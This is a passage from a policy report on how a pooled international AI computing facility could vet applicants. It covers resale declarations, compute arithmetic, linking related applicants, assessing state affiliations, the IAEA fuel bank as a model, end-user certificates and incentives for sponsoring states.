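A pooled facility could bar resale unless the applicant declares it. BIS suggests asking chip buyers whether they will use the product themselves, keep it in stock, resell it to a named customer or use it to provide cloud services. The facility could similarly ask applicants whether they will use their compute hours for their own work, train models for clients or let outsiders log in.

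Clients should then face the same checks as if they had applied themselves. If a consultancy plans to use 60,000 GPU-hours to train a model for a bank, the bank would go through the tier 3 checks. This would prevent a refused applicant from getting the same hours through a respectable supplier. Checking every client wouldn't be practical for a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because the company can't name every user in advance. In that case, staff could check only the clients who will receive a trained model or direct its training.

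Staff can look for undeclared resale before approval too. If an applicant asks for time for its own research but advertises cheap GPU rental on its website, staff should ask how it will keep the two apart. They should also question an applicant whose list of users includes people with email addresses at another company.

### Comparing the request with the work

The example firm says it wants to tune an existing language model to draft contracts. The model has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The firm plans to train it on 50 billion tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

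6 × 7 × 10^9 × 50 × 10^9 = 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, the job needs about 1,500 GPU-hours, worth about $7,500. The firm has asked for 400,000 GPU-hours, or 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 270 times what the job needs.

Some of the gap could be legitimate, since training runs fail and developers repeat them with different settings. But even 20 complete repeats would use less than 8% of the request.

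The firm might also want to run the finished model for its customers. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and chips usually do this less efficiently than they do training. At 10% utilisation, 400,000 hours would produce about 10 trillion tokens, or 56 billion a day for six months. If each customer used 10,000 tokens a day, the firm would need more than five million daily customers to use them all, which a contract-drafting start-up with no sales record would find hard to justify.

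The request is, however, large enough to train a new model of the same size from scratch on nearly 14 trillion tokens. The founder may be planning to do this and have described the project badly. Founders may also ask for far more than they need because they fear they won't get a second chance, especially under a cap. Staff should ask for a list of planned runs, with the model size, number of tokens and number of repeats for each.

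Reviewers should also ask about the training data. Fifty billion tokens is roughly 37 billion English words, or about 375,000 novels. A firm ready to train on that much text should be able to say where it came from and show a sample.

If the answers don't account for all the hours requested, staff can approve the part of the request that makes sense. An allocation of 7,000 hours, the tier 1 maximum, would be more than four times what the described job needs. The firm could do its stated work without staff having to decide whether the founder was dishonest. Staff should still take into account what they already know about the firm's owners, even though tier 1 doesn't normally include an ownership check.

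This arithmetic compares the request with the stated job. Avellar and Grunewald describe a separate check that compares the stated job with the customer's line of business, using registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, would prompt questions. They would limit the check to customers above a set size. Because customers can falsify the records they supply, accredited auditors with local expertise would carry it out.

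They rate the cross-check "Low", which on their scale means that it helps to flag problems but that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it if it were used alone, for instance by using a company whose business justifies heavy computing. Both comparisons are most useful for catching careless fronts and correcting honest applicants who ask for too much.

### Linking applications before judging them

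The example firm's request is equivalent to 91 chips running continuously, or about 1.4 million TPP. Eight identical firms would total 11.6 million, just under the American threshold of 12 million. A ninth would bring the total to 13 million. Together the nine would have 3.6 million GPU-hours, enough for 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

If nine reviewers each read one file, they would see nine young companies, all far below the threshold. The facility therefore has to look for links between applicants before anyone judges an application. Morrison Foerster explain that the American rule adds together linked data centres, and a pooled facility could do the same with applicants under common control.

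Linking matters even more in tier 1, where software could approve 58 companies at the 7,000-hour limit without anyone checking who owns them. Together, those companies would be asking for more hours than the example firm.

Software would compare the contact details, payment accounts, directors and login devices in each new application with those in all earlier files. Rare matches should count for much more than common ones. Two companies that pay from the same bank account are almost certainly connected, whereas two that use the same large formation agent probably aren't.

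Software that compares 10,000 applications with one another checks about 50 million pairs. If a particular match occurs by chance in one pair in 100,000, the software will produce about 500 false links. Similar wording in two project descriptions is especially weak evidence of a connection, because many applicants now write them with the same few chatbots.

When companies appear to be linked, staff should ask who directs each one's work. Nine start-ups may share an address and an investor because they joined the same business incubator. If each has its own founders, data and project, staff should judge them separately. If one person gives the orders at all nine, the facility should add up their compute hours and vet them as a single applicant. It should refuse them only for reasons that would justify refusing one company of that size.

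Connected companies may apply months apart, so the software should keep comparing new applications with approved users for as long as those users' hours count towards the 12-month total. When it finds a strong link, staff could hold the new request while they ask about it, without immediately cutting off the companies already approved.

The facility would still miss applicants who rented the rest of their computing elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald expect customers to spread work across several cloud providers to avoid limits, and they suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves large data centres in private hands, so a pooled facility would need a similar arrangement with their operators. The facility and the operators could exchange coded identifiers for customers and payment accounts, and open the underlying files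 only when two codes matched.

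## Judging ties to a state in firms, universities and researchers

Many ties to a state are public, although a front company hides who is behind it. A university may advertise its defence laboratory on its website, and a professor may list a ministry post on a CV. Staff then have to judge whether the tie gives a government any say over what the applicant does with the computing time. The facility's members decide whether to admit military users, and staff apply their policy.

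### What each kind of tie shows

Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these ties leads a government to direct someone's computing, so their relative strength is a matter of judgement.

A defence contract for the proposed project is the clearest evidence of a tie to the state, because the armed forces have already specified the work and paid for it. A contract for other work is much weaker evidence, because a university's oceanographers may forecast waves for the navy while its linguists have no contact with the armed forces. Staff can look for contracts in procurement notices, annual reports and the acknowledgements of research papers.

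In a joint laboratory, military and civilian researchers share equipment and sometimes passwords. Kharon reported that a national laboratory inside Shanghai Jiao Tong University's materials school was involved in hypersonic weapons research, including components for anti-ship missiles, while it kept research ties with American universities and companies. This is a strong reason to question an applicant from that laboratory but only a weak one to question a law student on the same campus, so staff should record the laboratory as well as the university. They can find joint laboratories through founding agreements, reports of opening ceremonies, and papers whose authors list both institutions.

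A personal appointment matters most when its holder would control the account. Staff pages and patents list many posts but rarely the duties attached to them. An honorary professor may give one lecture a year, while the head of a ministry laboratory takes orders from the ministry. Vetting staff should therefore ask for the appointment letter.

The ownership chart that staff have already drawn shows whether a state owns any of a firm. A government that owns most of a firm can replace its managers, but the firm may still want computing time only for an ordinary purpose, such as improving a railway timetable. Ownership is a poor guide for universities because so many are public, and knowing which body supervises a university is more useful. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reported in 2019 that defence conglomerates supervised nine Chinese universities.

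State funding is usually weak evidence of state control, since governments pay for much of the world's research. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reported in July 2026 that even American universities take money from foreign entities on US government watch lists. The terms of the grant matter more than the amount. A funder has considerable control if it owns the results or can veto publication, but very little if it only pays for a scholarship and asks for an annual letter.

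Some states have published laws that oblige organisations to assist them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Such a law makes it possible for the state to direct an applicant, but it applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a children's hospital, so it doesn't help staff choose between them. Other countries can also compel companies to help their intelligence services, though companies can contest such orders more easily in some countries than in others.

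Nationality is the easiest tie to prove, because a passport shows it, but it is also the weakest. It roughly indicates which government could put pressure on a person or on relatives at home. It is unreliable for people who emigrated as children and even less reliable for people who fled.

### Canada's attestations

Canada screens researchers who apply for federal grants to advance a sensitive technology. Since May 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, everyone with a named role in such a grant has had to sign an attestation that they have no current affiliation with a "named research organization" and receive no money or other support from one. Students and assistants without a named role don't have to sign, but they must also be free of such ties while they work on the project.

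The organisations on Canada's Named Research Organizations list have connections to military, defence or state security bodies that could threaten Canada's security. The Government of Canada calls its research security policies "country-agnostic", but OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON* lists China, Iran and Russia as the countries those policies target.

The policy covers only current affiliations. A researcher who has one can resign and then apply. The government suggests keeping the resignation letter, because the former employer's website may still list the researcher years later. Publishing a paper with someone from a named organisation doesn't create an affiliation, but that person must take no part in the research the grant funds.

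Twice a year, funding agencies check a small random sample of grants they have already awarded. They draw the sample by application number so that names can't influence the choice, and send Public Safety Canada the attestations and a project summary rather than the whole application. They also look into specific tips.

This method would suit small requests at a pooled facility. For large ones, staff would need to check the attestation before approval, since nobody can take back a finished model. The facility should also not copy Canada's exemption for research that merely uses a technology. That rule exempts, for example, a social scientist who sorts data with AI. Nearly every applicant to an AI computing centre could claim the same exemption, and computing time is what the facility is trying to control.

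A facility could not simply adopt Canada's list either. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is on an American sanctions list but not on Canada's. According to a briefing note from Public Safety Canada (2024), this is because Canada's list covers settings where researchers exchange information freely, and other rules already govern work with the institute's high-security laboratories. A facility would have to judge which organisations are dangerous when they have computing time, so its list might leave out some of Canada's names and add others.

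### Britain's checks on individuals

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) checks foreign students and researchers before they work on subjects that could be used in weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. Whether someone needs a certificate depends first on nationality. The University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* says place of residence makes no difference and dual nationals are exempt if either nationality is. An Iranian citizen who has lived in Canada for 20 years therefore needs a certificate unless they also hold Canadian citizenship or another exempt nationality.

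ATAS applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, according to the record of a January 2026 debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). The minister, Seema Malhotra, said that officials dealt with about 98% of them within 30 working days, which leaves roughly 700 late cases a year. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, described delays of up to six months and said that delays had affected the start dates of a tenth of the ATAS students at the University of St Andrews. Companies had also pulled out of university projects because they couldn't wait. These figures don't show how many people ATAS refuses, which would be more useful to anyone designing a similar check.

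One case raised in the debate also shows the harm done when applicants have nobody to call. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was waiting for an ATAS certificate when his father died. If he had left Britain, he would have had to restart his applications, so he stayed and missed the funeral. Chamberlain's staff could find only one email address for the scheme, and someone on the helpline of the Foreign Office, which runs ATAS, didn't know what it was. Once the case reached the right team, officials finished it in about 14 days. A pooled facility could avoid much of this by giving each applicant a named contact and a way to request urgent treatment.

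ATAS has one advantage over a list of institutions, because it lets officials look at what a particular person has studied and plans to do. But this also means the applicant can't predict the result.

### Lists of universities

ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker is a public database that staff could search in minutes. It had 186 entries in mid-2026, and its editors added pages for another 24 institutions in September. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* describes the method. Researchers count each institution's defence laboratories and defence research topics, note its supervising agency and its partnerships with arms makers, and look for known cases of espionage. They rate the risk from "low" to "very high". At the launch in 2019, 92 institutions were in the top category, according to The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities*.

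ASPI says its tracker is neither a blacklist nor a tool for profiling individuals. The tracker's evidence is more useful than its ratings, because some ratings include factors that have little to do with computing. Shanghai University's "high" rating, for example, partly reflects its links to China's territorial claims at sea. But the evidence gets harder to check over time. Some of the Chinese web pages ASPI cited disappeared after the 2019 release.

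The tracker covers only China, and the US State Department helped pay for the original version, so Chinese members of a pooled facility would object to its use as an official test. They could also ask how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs the Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, would rate under the same criteria. If the facility uses criteria like these, it will have to apply them to all applicants.

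The American Entity List, which restricts exports, includes universities but doesn't list them separately. Staff would have to look for them among the more than 3,400 entries that Kharon reported in September 2025. Officials can add an organisation if they determine that it is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) gives an average gap of 35 days between additions from 2018 to 2024. The pause in additions through the first half of 2026 was the longest since 2008.

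The Pentagon keeps another list, under Section 1286 of a defence law, for foreign research institutions. It has 130 entries, 88 of them in China, according to *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. Kharon reports that the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research involving these institutions since the 2026 fiscal year began. The Pentagon has also warned researchers that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution could harm their eligibility for federal money. This comes close to treating a co-author's affiliation as the researcher's own, whereas Canada says that affiliations don't pass between co-authors.

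### Whether the tie should be enough

In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities to the 1286 list. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) described this as extending the restrictions beyond military-linked institutions. Kharon disagrees that these schools lack military links. It found that Fudan's microelectronics school includes among its guiding goals "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

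Cleary's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon added dozens of names to its list of "Chinese military companies", including some of China's largest publicly traded companies, in fields from e-commerce to biotechnology. Because these businesses are so varied, staff who find a match should look for the contract or shareholder behind the listing.

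The case for refusing applicants on affiliation alone is that if a government can order any firm or scholar to help it, and punish those who refuse, an applicant's honesty offers little protection. A clean record doesn't help much either, because the order may come after approval. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, argues that China coordinates spying through channels that run from its intelligence agencies to nominally private firms, and that insiders do the most damage. ASPI's 2019 research found that at least 15 civilian universities in China had been implicated in cyberattacks, illegal exports or espionage.

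Opponents reply that a rule based on what a state could demand amounts to a rule against everyone who lives there. Canada's government, which keeps its own list, says that excluding people by country of origin or ethnicity is discriminatory and does not make research more secure. Opponents would rather judge applicants by what they have done, or by any post they hold that carries real duties.

The compulsion argument is right that past conduct can't rule out a future order, but it doesn't identify the applicants a government would choose. A government that wanted computing time for a weapons project would probably turn first to people it already employs, who have the skills and can keep a secret. Coercing an unrelated doctoral student for 2,000 GPU-hours would be risky and gain it little. A worldwide cap might change this, because the government's own clusters would be under inspection, making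 other people's allocations more valuable to it.

A legal duty to assist the state is a good reason to look harder at a request as large as 400,000 hours, since the state might order an applicant to help it use that much compute. The duty alone is a poor reason to refuse anyone, and refusing on that basis would exclude every applicant from China. A refusal should rest on a specific tie between the state and the project, such as a contract, a post or control over the results.

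### What happened under the China Initiative

The United States tried a version of the affiliation approach through criminal law. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter espionage and the theft of trade secrets, and ended it in 2022 after complaints that it singled out Chinese and Asian-American researchers.

By September 2021 the China Initiative had produced 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to Justice Department figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). The government presented no evidence of espionage or the theft of secrets in any of those four cases. Outside universities, prosecutors had brought 16 espionage and trade-secret cases and won four convictions or guilty pleas. The FBI's director had told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic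 espionage cases with links to the Chinese government. These figures show that the university cases were poor at finding spying, but not that spying was rare, because some of the court cases were unfinished and spying is hard to prove in public.

Many of these cases concerned undisclosed ties. In January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, after prosecutors concluded that they couldn't sustain the case (Thomas 2022, American Institute of Physics). That September, another judge acquitted the Kansas chemist Franklin Tao of fraud charges over an undisclosed part-time job at a Chinese university (Thomas 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). An appeals court threw out Tao's one remaining conviction in 2024.

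Some evidence points the other way. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, investigated scientists' foreign ties, and universities found nothing to support its suspicions in only 14 of 246 cases. Undisclosed ties were evidently real and fairly common among the people it chose to investigate. But a scientist who hides a second salary has broken a rule about honesty, which is very different from taking a government's orders.

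Racial bias is harder to establish. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, in the Cardozo Law Review, found statistical differences suggesting that the government prosecuted innocent Asian defendants for espionage more often than innocent people of other races. But the article says its data can't rule out a real rise in offending.

The initiative probably deterred scientists who had done nothing wrong. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, traced the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers and found a steady increase in Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States back to China. 张 (2026), in *重启“中国行动计划”？*, a commentary in a Chinese state science newspaper, quotes figures from the published research showing that departures rose by 75% and numbered 2,621 in 2021. Addresses don't show why people moved, and the pandemic happened in the same years. However, Xie and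 colleagues also surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin academics at American universities and found fear and anxiety that led them to consider leaving or to stop applying for federal grants.

*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* used a better comparison, tracking more than 113,000 scientists who had worked either with colleagues in China or only with foreign colleagues elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the productivity of those with colleagues in China fell relative to the others', especially as measured by citations. In interviews described in SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, some scientists said they had felt forced to choose between American funding and Chinese colleagues, and often changed their research topics. Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries' science, analysis finds* reports that ethnically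 Chinese graduate students also became 16% less likely to attend American doctoral programmes.

A question on an application form is much less frightening than an FBI investigation, so a pooled facility should expect smaller effects. The effects could grow if applicants feared that their answers would reach prosecutors, and that fear has returned. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not yet led to charges (Seth 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). The facility should define an affiliation precisely, let applicants correct honest mistakes, and state in advance the few circumstances in which it would pass an answer to the police.

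### A student whose supervisor works at a defence laboratory

Suppose a doctoral student at a civilian university asks for 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model that predicts how metal alloys weaken in heat. The request is worth $100,000 and comes to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, in the middle of tier 2. Such alloys are used in both power stations and missiles. The university is not on any list and the student has no other job, but the supervisor holds a part-time post at a defence laboratory that appears on the Canadian and American lists and has a "very high" rating from ASPI.

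| System | Likely outcome | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's policy | No grant while the supervisor takes part | Whether the project advances a listed technology |
| ATAS | No check, or a decision by officials | The student's nationality, and whether the work is in Britain |
| ASPI's tracker | No decision, but a warning about the laboratory | Whether staff look up the supervisor's second employer |
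| Entity List | Probably no licence needed for the student | Whether the laboratory would be a party or the real user |
| Section 1286 list | No Pentagon money if the laboratory is involved; otherwise a warning | How closely the supervisor is involved |

ATAS gives the oddest result, because a student with a passport from an exempt country would pass without anyone asking about the supervisor, and a remote user who never came to Britain wouldn't need a certificate.

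A tier 2 review doesn't normally check for state affiliation. The reviewer would most likely notice the supervisor's post at the laboratory while comparing the proposal with past work, because the supervisor's papers give the laboratory's address. The reviewer should then move the application up a tier and find out who pays the student, who supplied the data and who will receive the model. The university's research office can check its payroll or scholarship records to confirm who pays the student.

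If the laboratory pays for the work or expects to get the model, it is an end user, and staff should apply the facility's policy on military users even if the student means well. If the laboratory has no part in the project, refusing the application would punish the student for someone else's job. Staff could instead approve it with conditions.

They could approve a named project and list the planned training runs, the data and the people allowed to log in, excluding the supervisor. A change of purpose would then be a clear breach, though somebody would still have to check the jobs against the list.

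A smaller allotment would limit the loss if staff misjudged the case. With 5,000 hours the student could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP and show some results before asking for more. But a few thousand hours may be enough to adapt an existing model for the laboratory, so this condition is weak on its own.

Assigning the student a different supervisor for the project deals with the tie more directly. Canada's rules lead to much the same arrangement, since the student could join a funded project as long as the person from the listed laboratory stayed out of it. The new supervisor should direct the work and examine the results, and the head of department should confirm this in writing. Otherwise the first supervisor might keep control through the student's degree or job references. If a department has only one expert on alloys, the facility could accept an outside co-supervisor.

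Staff should also ask whether the student plans to publish the model. If so, the defence laboratory can download it like anyone else, and keeping the supervisor away from the account would protect very little. The reviewers would then have to decide whether to accept the laboratory having the finished model. If they don't accept this, they should restrict the model's release or refuse the project, whoever supervises it.

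## Vetting states, and relying on states to vouch for others

A government can answer many of the questions that the facility's staff ask about its universities and firms. It can find out who is on a defence laboratory's payroll, and it can often compel a company to name its owners. But it may also want computing time for itself, or want the facility to admit an applicant that should be refused. The facility must therefore vet states before deciding how far to trust what they say about others.

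Most of the checks used on firms don't work on states, which have no company register entry or beneficial owner. A state's identity is rarely in doubt, except when two rival governments claim to represent the same country. In that case, the facility could follow the United Nations' decision about who holds the country's seat. Staff also have to confirm that the ministry signing the application has the authority to do so.

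States are harder to vet than firms because staff have no higher authority to ask. Staff can check a firm's claims against its home country's records, but if they ask a state about its military plans, the answer comes from the applicant. They have to judge that answer by what inspectors have found in the state in the past and by the treaties it has ratified. They also need to know whether the government controls the people who will use the compute. A science ministry may make a promise about an army laboratory in good faith, but it can't keep that promise if the laboratory ignores it.

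### The uranium bank

The closest existing model is a reactor fuel bank in Kazakhstan owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. It holds low-enriched uranium, which fuels power stations but would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. The IAEA's governing Board approved the bank in December 2010, and the agency signed the hosting agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015, according to Rauf (2015). World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* quotes the agency's acting head declaring the bank operational. No state appears to have drawn on it yet, so its rules, though carefully designed, are untested.

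A state can buy from the bank only if it meets all of the conditions published by the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to one of its nuclear power plants.
- It can't get fuel from the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest annual report concluded that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any issue about safeguards there. (Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.)
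- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA will apply it to the fuel from the bank.

The Board wrote these criteria in advance. The Director General decides whether a particular request meets them and keeps the Board informed, so members don't vote on each other's requests. A pooled facility should copy this arrangement, because if board members voted on every state's application, they would soon be trading approvals.

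The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and signs a supply agreement. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and not for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it to anyone else unless the IAEA agrees. Safeguards, safety standards and physical protection apply throughout.

The first two conditions make the bank a last resort, so they don't apply to a facility that would be many countries' normal source of computing. The other three conditions apply with changes.

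The condition about diversion covers only *declared* material, so a state could meet it even if the IAEA had not concluded that the state had no secret plant. Under a compute cap, a clean record at declared data centres would be even less reassuring, because a state that wanted to cheat would probably do it in an undeclared one. The facility should also ask whether inspectors have been able to look for hidden clusters and what they found, since finding nothing means little if they were refused visas.

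Under the condition about open issues, a state's rivals could block its access by keeping a complaint before the board. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists protection against political manipulation and clearly agreed eligibility criteria among the qualities that any shared fuel scheme needs. As one safeguard, a complaint could stop blocking access after six months unless the board voted to renew it.

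A 2009 draft of the bank's criteria did not require a comprehensive agreement, only safeguards on the supplied uranium. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of IAEA safeguards, pointed out that this would have opened the bank to nuclear-weapon states and to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Russia's fuel reserve was open only to non-nuclear-weapon states. He also found it remarkable that the draft criteria included nothing on security or safety. For compute, the equivalent of requiring a comprehensive agreement would be to admit only states that had opened all their large data centres to inspection. Without this rule, a state could keep its best clusters for unsupervised work and send its civilian researchers to the shared facility.

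According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, users of Russia's reserve keep the right to develop their own enrichment and don't have to accept extra inspections. These terms make the offer easier to accept, but a compute treaty could not offer terms this generous, because its whole purpose is to limit what states build for themselves.

Suppliers can make promises too. Under a draft model agreement described by the IAEA, a supplier state would promise not to interrupt fuel deliveries or add demands beyond international obligations and its own published export standards. A pooled facility needs similar promises from its host country and the countries that make its chips, because any of them could otherwise cut off a member state during an unrelated dispute.

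The comparison is weakest on onward transfer. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but they can't tell from a trained model how many copies exist, so a state's promise not to pass the model on is much harder to verify.

### What a government's signature is worth

Arms exporters have relied on such promises for decades. Before a government licenses an arms sale abroad, it usually asks for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will receive the goods and what they are for. If the buyer is a state body, the certificate normally comes from its government.

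*End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010) compares what the European Union, the OSCE (a European security organisation) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of exporting states) recommend that these certificates contain. All three treat the names of the parties, the goods, their quantity or value, the destination and the intended use as essential. Where appropriate, the buyer should also undertake not to use the goods for anything else. A ban on re-export is optional in all three, and only Wassenaar's list includes consent to on-site inspections. A government can therefore sign a certificate that follows the EU or OSCE recommendations without agreeing to inspections.

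Some governments sign end-user certificates with much less detail. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce a 2005 certificate, allegedly from Equatorial Guinea's security ministry, that doesn't name the exporter, so several dealers in several countries could have used it. Another, allegedly from Chad, has no official seal, and its serial number is left blank. Conflict Armament Research's *End-User Documentation* examined documents from actual deliveries and found certification practices "deeply inconsistent".

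Better forms would catch the careless cases, but corrupt officials are a bigger problem. The Small Arms Survey (2008) found that many misused certificates are genuine government documents that traffickers obtained from such officials. Sometimes the official also agrees to confirm the document later. Calling an independently found number works well against forged university letters, but it fails if the person who answers is complicit.

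Honest governments have failed too. In 2005, dealers used British import licences to get permission to export more than 100,000 assault rifles, rocket launchers and mortars from Bosnia. At least 78,000 rifles reached Britain, but at least one shipment went to Iraqi government forces. A Swiss certificate from the same year covered 30,000 rifles, of which 4,272 reached Switzerland. The broker cancelled the Swiss import licence only after the shipments to Iraq, and said someone else had used the papers. Both countries had strict arms laws, but neither compared what it had authorised with what arrived until it was too late.

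A buyer can also keep the goods and change what it does with them. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* therefore treats the end user and the end use as separate questions. According to testimony on openparliament.ca about Canadian sensors sold to Turkey, some permits recorded the end use only as far as Baykar, the drone manufacturer, because it built the sensors into a new product. A state could similarly declare that its science ministry will train a model, then let the army build the model into something else. The state's promise to a pooled facility should cover later versions of the model and the products that contain it.

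These cases don't show how often certificates fail, because investigators look where weapons have turned up. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2019) cites more than 11,093 documented diversions in 23 conflict countries since 2011, but doesn't say how many deliveries were not diverted.

A facility could avoid some of the failures by writing its own form, as Sweden does for arms exports. Swedish exporters have their customers complete certificates on banknote paper, and a signed copy comes back through the Swedish embassy. The facility could give each form a number that is valid for one application and expires after 90 days. Because it meters every GPU-hour, it also wouldn't have to ask whether the compute was delivered, but it would still have to find out who was using the account.

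### Who should do the checking

The members could set up one central vetting office, leave the work to national authorities that sponsor their own applicants, or accredit private auditors.

The best argument for a central office is consistency. A Kenyan start-up and a Canadian one would face the same questions, and the staff could compare all applications to find companies that share a payment account. No government would have to approve an applicant it disliked. However, the office would have to read documents from a hundred countries without access to their police or tax files. Some member states would also object to foreign officials investigating their citizens.

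National authorities know the local languages and hold the relevant records. They can visit a laboratory within a day, and they can prosecute someone who lies to them, which an international office can't. If each authority vets its own country's applicants, the central office's workload also grows more slowly. But a government that controls sponsorship can sponsor friendly professors and ignore the rest. Refugees and dissidents would need a way to apply directly.

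Robert Trager and others have proposed certifying jurisdictions instead of individual AI firms, in one of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review. An international body that certified jurisdictions could concentrate on a few dozen regulators. It would depend heavily on those regulators, though, and even a good regulator can exempt its own country's military.

Private auditors can take on extra work quickly, and the facility can drop a bad one without causing a diplomatic incident. They would be particularly useful in countries whose government is too poor to run a vetting office or too hostile for applicants to trust. But auditors want repeat business, and if applicants choose and pay them, strict auditors will lose customers. The company-formation agents who let so many people skip identification are a discouraging precedent. The facility should assign the auditors itself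 and pay them from a common fee.

I think the decision should stay with central reviewers, and national authorities and auditors should supply evidence. The IAEA works roughly this way. States keep accounts of their nuclear material and report them, and the agency checks the accounts and reaches its own conclusion. For a tier 3 request, a national authority could confirm the applicant's payroll and tax records while an auditor visited the office, and two central reviewers would decide. Tier 1 applicants wouldn't need a sponsor.

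### When the sponsor wants the barred user admitted

Suppose the facility bars military users, and a defence ministry wants 400,000 GPU-hours. It asks the science ministry to sponsor a new "Institute for Applied Materials". The institute has a building, a director with a civilian doctorate and an entry on the education ministry's list. Every official the facility's staff call confirms that the institute is civilian, because the government has decided they should.

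The facility needs to check a sponsoring state's vetting against evidence from other sources, because more paperwork from the same government won't help. The state also needs to have something to lose if an applicant it vouched for proves untrustworthy.

The facility could start by re-checking a random sample of the applicants each state has sponsored. If a state has sponsored 200 applicants and ten of them should have been refused, 40 re-checks have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten, and 13 re-checks have about an even chance. But if only two of the 200 should have been refused, the chance with 40 re-checks falls to 36%, and a second check can also miss what the first one missed. Random sampling is therefore likely to miss a state that cheats only occasionally. Staff should re-check every sponsored request in tier 3 and use sampling for smaller requests.

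The sponsor's own quota could be at stake. If the ministry values all hours equally and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 2 million hours to make sponsoring the false institute a bad bet:

400,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000,000

A country with 10 million hours a year could lose 2 million, but one with a quota of 1 million couldn't. The ministry may also value weapons work far above crop forecasting, in which case even a penalty of 2 million hours would be too small to deter it. If better checks raised the chance of catching it to 90%, a penalty of about 440,000 hours would be enough, so the facility would do better to improve its checks than to threaten huge penalties.

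Quota penalties also affect people who did nothing wrong. A student could lose computing time because of a decision by their country's defence ministry. The facility should cut government bodies' hours first and leave existing projects alone.

Graded trust avoids some of this by making sponsors earn lighter checks. For nuclear inspections, 53 states had qualified by 2014 for a system that can include fewer or less intensive inspections at declared sites, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The agency may use only six factors, all technical, to tailor inspections to a country. One is cooperation, which includes how quickly the state answers questions and whether it gives inspectors visas. A fixed list is easier to defend than a general impression of which governments are trustworthy.

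Staff at a pooled facility might repeat all the checks on a new sponsor's first 20 applicants and, if they found no serious errors, on one in five after that. A patient government could build up a good record and then use it to get the one applicant it cares about approved, which is another reason never to relax the checks in tier 3.

Members could also review each other's vetting offices, as countries in the FATF system do with anti-money-laundering controls. In a FATF review, officials from other countries visit, assess the laws and separately judge whether they work. The results are public, and countries with serious weaknesses can be put on a list that makes foreign banks wary of them. Reviewers of a sponsor should work through a sample of its real files, because they can't learn much about what staff do from a manual. Peer review is good at finding underfunded or careless offices. It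 is less likely to catch a competent office that lies about one file, and it happens too rarely to stop a particular application.

Sponsoring states may hesitate to report their own mistakes if they lose hours for every one. A state should keep its quota if it discovers that it approved a bad applicant and promptly tells the facility, but lose hours if it hid the problem or knowingly approved the applicant.

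### Levels of membership

The facility could also give states different levels of access. Petropoulos and colleagues propose this for a European "CERN for AI". Full members would vote and could use models with the highest security classification. Partial members would have access only to less sensitive work, such as products that run in the cloud and basic research without security implications. Both would pay, though full members would pay considerably more. Both would also have to meet set criteria, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with a stricter standard for full members.

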